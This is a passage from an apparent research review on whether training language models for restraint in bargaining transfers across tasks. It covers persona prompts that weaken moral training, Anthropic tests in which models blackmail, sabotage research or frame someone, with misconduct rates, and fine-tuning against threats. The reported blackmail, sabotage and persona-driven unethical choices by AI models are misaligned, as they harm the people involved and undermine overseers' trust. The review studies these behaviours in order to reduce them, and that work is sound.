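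| Trained on | Tested on | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist price haggling | Marketplace purchases | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Marketplace purchases | Craigslist price haggling | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Deal-or-No-Deal (dividing items) | CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Calendar scheduling | Craigslist price haggling | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Calendar scheduling | Job interview | 0.48 | 0.31 |

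The experimenters conclude that transfer follows the structure of the game, since the largest gains were between the two tasks about prices. Those tasks have different interfaces and counterparts, so the model learned more than a fixed script. But both tasks use the vocabulary of buyers, sellers and prices, so the results don't show whether the transfer depends on structure or wording. A sharper test would be to train a model on prices and then have it negotiate a single number in another setting, such as the length of a lease.

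These scores measure how much a model wins for its own side, so the training, if anything, reduced restraint. The results still show a risk in teaching restraint, because practice on one task can damage behaviour on another. A model that had practised scheduling meetings scored much lower at haggling than one with no practice.

*Pedagogical Games* tests whether training transfers further, from games that contain only numbers to unrelated text environments where a model can take harmful actions. Training with moral rewards reduced harmful actions by up to 35%. The training games and the test environments had no moral vocabulary in common, so a learned response to a word like "cooperate" can't explain the improvement.

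The benefit appeared only after training on repeated public goods games whose difficulty matched the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games did not produce it, possibly because a model can do well in them by copying its partner's last move. A group has no single partner to copy, so this habit may be of little use outside two-player games.

This result also limits what we can infer from Tennant and colleagues, whose training used a two-player game. A learned rule may carry over to other small games without affecting behaviour in a richer environment. And a drop in harmful actions doesn't show how a model would treat a binding commitment, which may not look harmful.

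### Trained behaviour under an assigned persona

Persona prompts can change how untrained models bargain, so they might also weaken trained restraint. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then gave them five kinds of persona that worked against the training. Singh tested the models on ethical dilemmas with four possible actions, not on bargaining games, and scored each action from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less ethical actions.

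The table shows results for the largest model, Gemma-2-27B.

| Training | Score without a persona | Average increase with a persona | Score as a named fictional character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.162 | 0.265 |
| Game points only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 0.275 |
| Game points and moral reward for moves | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.131 |
| Game points and reward for moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

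Moral training reduced the average effect of a persona by about four fifths. Training for game points alone made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the moral reward, not practice. In a larger test with 205 dilemmas, a version trained with hostile personas but random rewards also showed no clear improvement, which is good evidence that the content of the reward matters.

Named fictional characters were an important exception to the average. When the trained 27B model played one, its score was still about four times as high as without a persona. In the smaller Gemma-2-9B, moral training did not lower the score for such characters, which was 0.246 without training and 0.264 or 0.288 with the two kinds of moral reward. The same training nearly eliminated the effect of the other personas. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

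Training also lowered the 27B model's accuracy on a separate test of moral judgement from 78% to 66.5%. Singh found that the model still gave clear yes-or-no answers, so its judgements had changed, not just its ability to follow the format.

Singh trained on a two-player game, but *Pedagogical Games* found that this kind of training didn't transfer to unrelated environments. The results may be compatible. Without a persona, Singh's 27B model already behaved well before training, which improved its score by only 0.013 to 0.016. Most of the benefit appeared when a persona pushed the model towards bad behaviour. The models and tests also differ, so neither result refutes the other.

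### Training on cases and training on reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on examples close to the test with training on more distant material. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. These tests concern serious misconduct, not bargaining.

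The table shows the average rate of misconduct after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the AI also discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with such discussion | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
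| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation as the test had surprisingly little effect. Adding ethical reasoning to the answers had a much larger effect. In the training examples for the last row, the AI advised a person facing the temptation instead of facing it itself. The resulting model did as well as one trained on 28 times as much text about cases like the test.

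Training on situations similar to the test lowered misconduct on the test but not in a separate set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on cases like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in situations very different from the test more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases.

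The models trained on similar situations with ethical reasoning did well on the test but worse than the advice model in the audits. The variety of the training material, or its distance from the test, must therefore have mattered too, so the usual summary, that models should learn reasons as well as actions, is only part of the explanation. The quality of the material also made a large difference. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misconduct rose to 19%.

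One result closely resembles the effect of a label. In a story about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the temptation was the same. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on the name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model partly stopped acting as the character its safety training had shaped, and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

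The researchers made the background instructions more varied and added descriptions of software tools that were no use for the tasks to ordinary chat exercises. With these changes, misconduct on the tests fell faster during training. A developer could also vary the stories, option names and languages of bargaining exercises, so that no single surface feature always accompanies the right answer.

Documents a model reads before its exercises can also affect what it learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. If this extends to bargaining, documents explaining why irreversible moves are risky might lead a model to learn from its exercises to avoid that risk rather than a particular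 word.

Neither study tested this for bargaining, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand why their methods work. Other companies' models may also respond differently.

### Training responses to threats

The experiment closest to training commitment restraint concerns threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from things people care about. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a market. Bob could have his AI agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money,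 Bob suffers no harm.

This works only if the agent responds to both threats the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same. They recorded GPT-3.5's responses to the ordinary threats, then fine-tuned it to give the same responses to the matching money-burning threats. Fine-tuning worked much better than explaining the goal in a prompt.

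To check whether the model had simply learned to react to any mention of burning money, the experimenters included situations where it could prevent someone from burning money but nobody was making a threat. They also included pointless threats, which affected neither Bob's interests nor the surrogate goal. Fine-tuning had strong unwanted side effects in some of the tests.

Another method matched the accuracy of fine-tuning with fewer side effects. A model was prompted to detect a money-burning threat, then to rewrite it as an ordinary threat in a separate conversation, and finally to respond in a third conversation that contained only the rewritten version. If detection and rewriting work perfectly, the response can't depend on the original form of the threat. A similar system could translate a bargaining situation into a neutral description before a model decides whether to commit. But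 if the translation left out the rule against withdrawing a demand, the model would lack the most important fact.

This experiment trains a model to limit the harm from a threat, not to postpone a commitment. Also, only one of the two kinds of threat would hurt Bob, so they differ in more than wording.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to hold off on binding commitments and then tested it on a reworded task. Such an experiment could use the token-swap test. In training, "Circle" would always lock in a demand and "Square" would always wait to see the rival's position. The experimenters would then swap the names without changing the rules or payoffs. A model that had learned to recognise an irreversible move would switch to "Circle", while one that had learned to prefer the word "Square" would keep choosing it and lock in a demand.

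The result would be easier to interpret with arbitrary names than with "Commit" and "Wait". If "Wait" locked in a demand after the swap, a model might choose it for its ordinary meaning, regardless of what it had learned in training. The experimenters would also need to test the swap on the model before training, because many models already favour certain letters, words or positions.

A model that avoids the binding option in every game would also pass the swap, so committing would have to be the better choice in some games, as in the four-cell test. The selfish version of GPT-4o cooperated first in every dilemma, possibly because its training examples were lopsided.
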